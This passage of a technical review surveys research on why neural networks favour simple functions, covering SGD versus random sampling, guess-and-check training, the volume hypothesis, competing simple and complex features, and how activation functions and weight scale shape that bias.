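where $K(f)$ is the approximate length of the shortest description of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network. A function that needs a long description therefore can't be common. The bound does not guarantee that any function is common, so the sampling was necessary. They also drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The more probable labellings tended to be simpler, with fewer photographs close to a decision boundary.

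These results describe untrained networks. To apply them to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data.

### A million SGD runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They used SGD to train a fully connected ReLU network a million times on 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled even or odd. After each run they recorded the network's labels for the same 100 test images, and they counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched. About $10^{30}$ such functions are possible.

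Randomly sampling weights until they fit 10,000 examples is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that matches infinitely wide random networks. They drew a million functions from it, given the training data, and compared them with the functions found by SGD. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. Average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with the Gaussian process. The probabilities of finding particular functions also agreed well for Adam and other variants of SGD, and on clothing images and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's own bias is the main reason for good generalisation, while the optimiser and its hyperparameters cause "second order" differences.

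Both methods misclassified fewer than two of the 100 images on average, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so this overlap may exist largely because the same few images were hard for both.

A more serious limitation for this question is that the labels a network gives to ordinary test images can't show which feature it uses. In Shah and colleagues' stacked images, the digit and the photograph both match every label. Two networks that classified perfectly, one by the digit and the other by the photograph, would give the same 100 labels, and this method would count them as one function. A difference that is second order for test error could therefore determine whether a network uses a simple feature or a complex one.

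### Guess and check

Other researchers have trained networks without gradients. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient methods and two others on one image network, and with every method the network generalised far better than a linear model. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, tried several gradient-free methods. The simplest, guess and check, redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data.

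Fitting the training data does not guarantee good generalisation. In one experiment with a deliberately "poisoned" loss, SGD found networks that fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary training doesn't find such networks. According to the volume hypothesis, this is because networks that generalise well occupy far more of the space of possible weights than networks that fit the training data equally well but generalise badly. In support, Chiang and colleagues report that gradient-free methods matched SGD's test accuracy when there were few training examples.

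The training sets had to be small because guess and check quickly becomes impractical as examples are added. A classifier that labelled at random would fit 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also points out that the tasks were very simple.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% with SGD and 82.8% with guess and check. When they scaled the initial weights in the usual way, accuracy rose to 96.3% with SGD but hardly changed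 with guess and check.

The large initial weights produced large logits, so the cross-entropy gradients were tiny as soon as a network classified every training example correctly, and SGD almost stopped. Guess and check doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change how these ReLU networks classify inputs.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, and it improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. The networks that SGD reaches must therefore be a small and unusually accurate subset of those that fit the training data. When they widened the network, SGD's accuracy improved and the distance from the examples to the decision boundary increased, but the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, so they attribute the gain from width to SGD. When they added layers, guess and check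 became less accurate and SGD's accuracy either fell or did not change, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied binary networks with a sampling method that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The method let them examine training sets of intermediate size. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This may partly explain why Mingard and colleagues' results with 10,000 examples conflict with Peleg and Hein's with 16.

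### Two features that both fit

A short calculation explains why random sampling can generalise. Suppose a random network computes the target function exactly with probability $p$. Such a network fits every training set. A network with an error rate of at least $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Among random networks that fit, the expected ratio of bad ones to exact ones is therefore at most

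$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}.$$

If $p$ is one in ten billion, 600 examples are enough to bring this ratio below 0.001 for networks with at least 5% error. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a bound of this kind, in which the number of examples needed depends on $\log(1/p)$.

The probability $p$ is relatively large when a small network can compute the target, because a large network can contain a small one in very many ways. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend this argument to deep networks with continuous weights. Exact copies have zero probability in this setting, so they count near-copies instead. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ approximates the target, a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits the training data has an error of order $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove a weaker guarantee for when some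 training labels are corrupted.

All these results assume a single target function, as do the guess-and-check experiments in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025), where the sampled networks had to reproduce the outputs of one small network. If a simple and a complex feature both predict every label, a network that uses either one has zero error, and more data of the same kind won't rule out either. Random sampling then yields each in proportion to its share of weight space. In the two-input network, copying one particular input is about 13 times as likely as XOR, so sampling, too, would probably yield the simple feature more often.

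The prediction changes if the simple feature is sometimes wrong. Suppose it gives the wrong label in 5% of examples, and networks that use only this feature are ten billion times as common as networks that use the complex one. A network that uses only the simple feature fits all $n$ examples with probability $0.95^n$, so the advantage disappears at about 450 examples. Some networks would use the simple feature and memorise the exceptions, but these become rarer as the exceptions accumulate. With enough data, random sampling should therefore find mostly networks that use the complex feature. Marty and colleagues predict a similar switch from data compression, because the extra length needed to describe the complex function is eventually less than the length of the list of exceptions to the simple one.

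Shah and colleagues' networks did not make this switch with 40,000 examples and a simple feature that was 95% accurate. If random sampling would have switched with that many examples, gradient training is partly responsible for the bias on those data. Guess and check can't test this because it could never fit so many examples.

None of these sampling studies used a simple and a complex feature that compete to predict the label, and a search found no gradient-free study that did. Their results therefore support a general preference for simple functions, but only indirectly support a preference for one feature over another. Testing for a preference between features on the seven-input network would take little compute. The training data would contain only examples whose first input equals the XOR of two others, so that both the first input and the XOR predict the label. Randomly drawn networks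 that fit these examples would then label the remaining ones, and those labels would show which feature the networks use.

### One architecture, several optimisers

In gradient-training experiments with competing features, changing the optimiser can change which feature the same architecture relies on, so the architecture can't explain the difference. Dragutinović and colleagues found this when a digit competed with a pixel, and *The Rich and the Simple* reports it for a digit and a coloured patch.

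*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* proposes a more drastic change to the updates. The method trains a network, records the strongest directions in its weights, and trains again with the gradient's components along those directions removed. Repeating this was enough to learn complex features in a case of extreme simplicity bias. Whether it works in larger networks is still unknown.

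These experiments are compatible with Mingard and colleagues' results. The bias in the architecture may exclude nearly all of the $10^{30}$ possible functions and still leave several that fit the training data, such as one based on the digit and another based on the pixel. The optimiser can then affect which of them the network learns.

### Activation functions and weight scale

The bias in random networks also depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting function was. Their three measures agreed closely: the average frequency of the waves that make up the function, the average order of the polynomials that make it up, and how well its outputs compress.

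| Effect on complexity | Components |
|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar activation functions, small weights, layer normalisation, residual connections |
| None | width, size of the biases |
| Higher | other activation functions, large weights, more layers, multiplying hidden values together |

An activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, is the nonlinear function that follows each layer. With ReLU, almost every network with random weights computed a simple function, whatever the scale of the weights. Scaling up the input to a ReLU only scales up its output. Tanh, by contrast, is nearly a straight line for small inputs but close to a sudden step for large ones, so large weights make the network's output change abruptly. Layer normalisation removes this dependence on the size of the weights because it rescales the values before they reach the activation function.

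Teney and colleagues found that adding layers to plain ReLU networks had little effect on complexity. But Peleg and Hein infer that deeper ReLU networks compute more complex functions, because deeper networks with random weights fitted the training data less often. The results may differ because Teney and colleagues measured complexity on two-dimensional inputs, while Peleg and Hein used images.

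Teney and colleagues also built a network from sine waves that has no preference for low frequencies. They could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' random-sampling results when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, but not when they used this network. Random sampling therefore generalises only if the architecture already favours suitable functions. The sine-wave network was also practically useless when trained with gradient descent, so removing the preference for simple functions altogether isn't a good way to learn complex features.

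A milder change to the architecture can alter which feature a network learns. Teney and colleagues trained two-layer networks by gradient descent on images of a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. The digit and the colour both indicated the number the network had to predict. The researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, a small constant made the networks learn the colour more easily, and accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant. Shah and colleagues found no such benefit when they replaced ReLU with tanh on the slabs, possibly because tanh favours complex functions only when its inputs are large.

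*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* presents a method that learns the activation function as a curve of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a new network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve validation performance. One experiment used a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR in which both the digit and the photograph in each image predict the training label. A ReLU network relied on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph indicated the class. Tuning the curve for either the photograph or the digit shifted the network's reliance towards that part of the image.

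The tuning used validation images in which only the chosen feature predicted the label, so someone had to know which feature mattered, as with selection by worst-group accuracy. Even then, the tuned networks classified the photographs less accurately than a network trained on images where only the photograph predicted the label. With long enough training, the tuned networks went back to relying mainly on the simple features. The activation function stayed the same throughout each run, so the architecture alone can't explain this return, and gradient training on this loss must have contributed.
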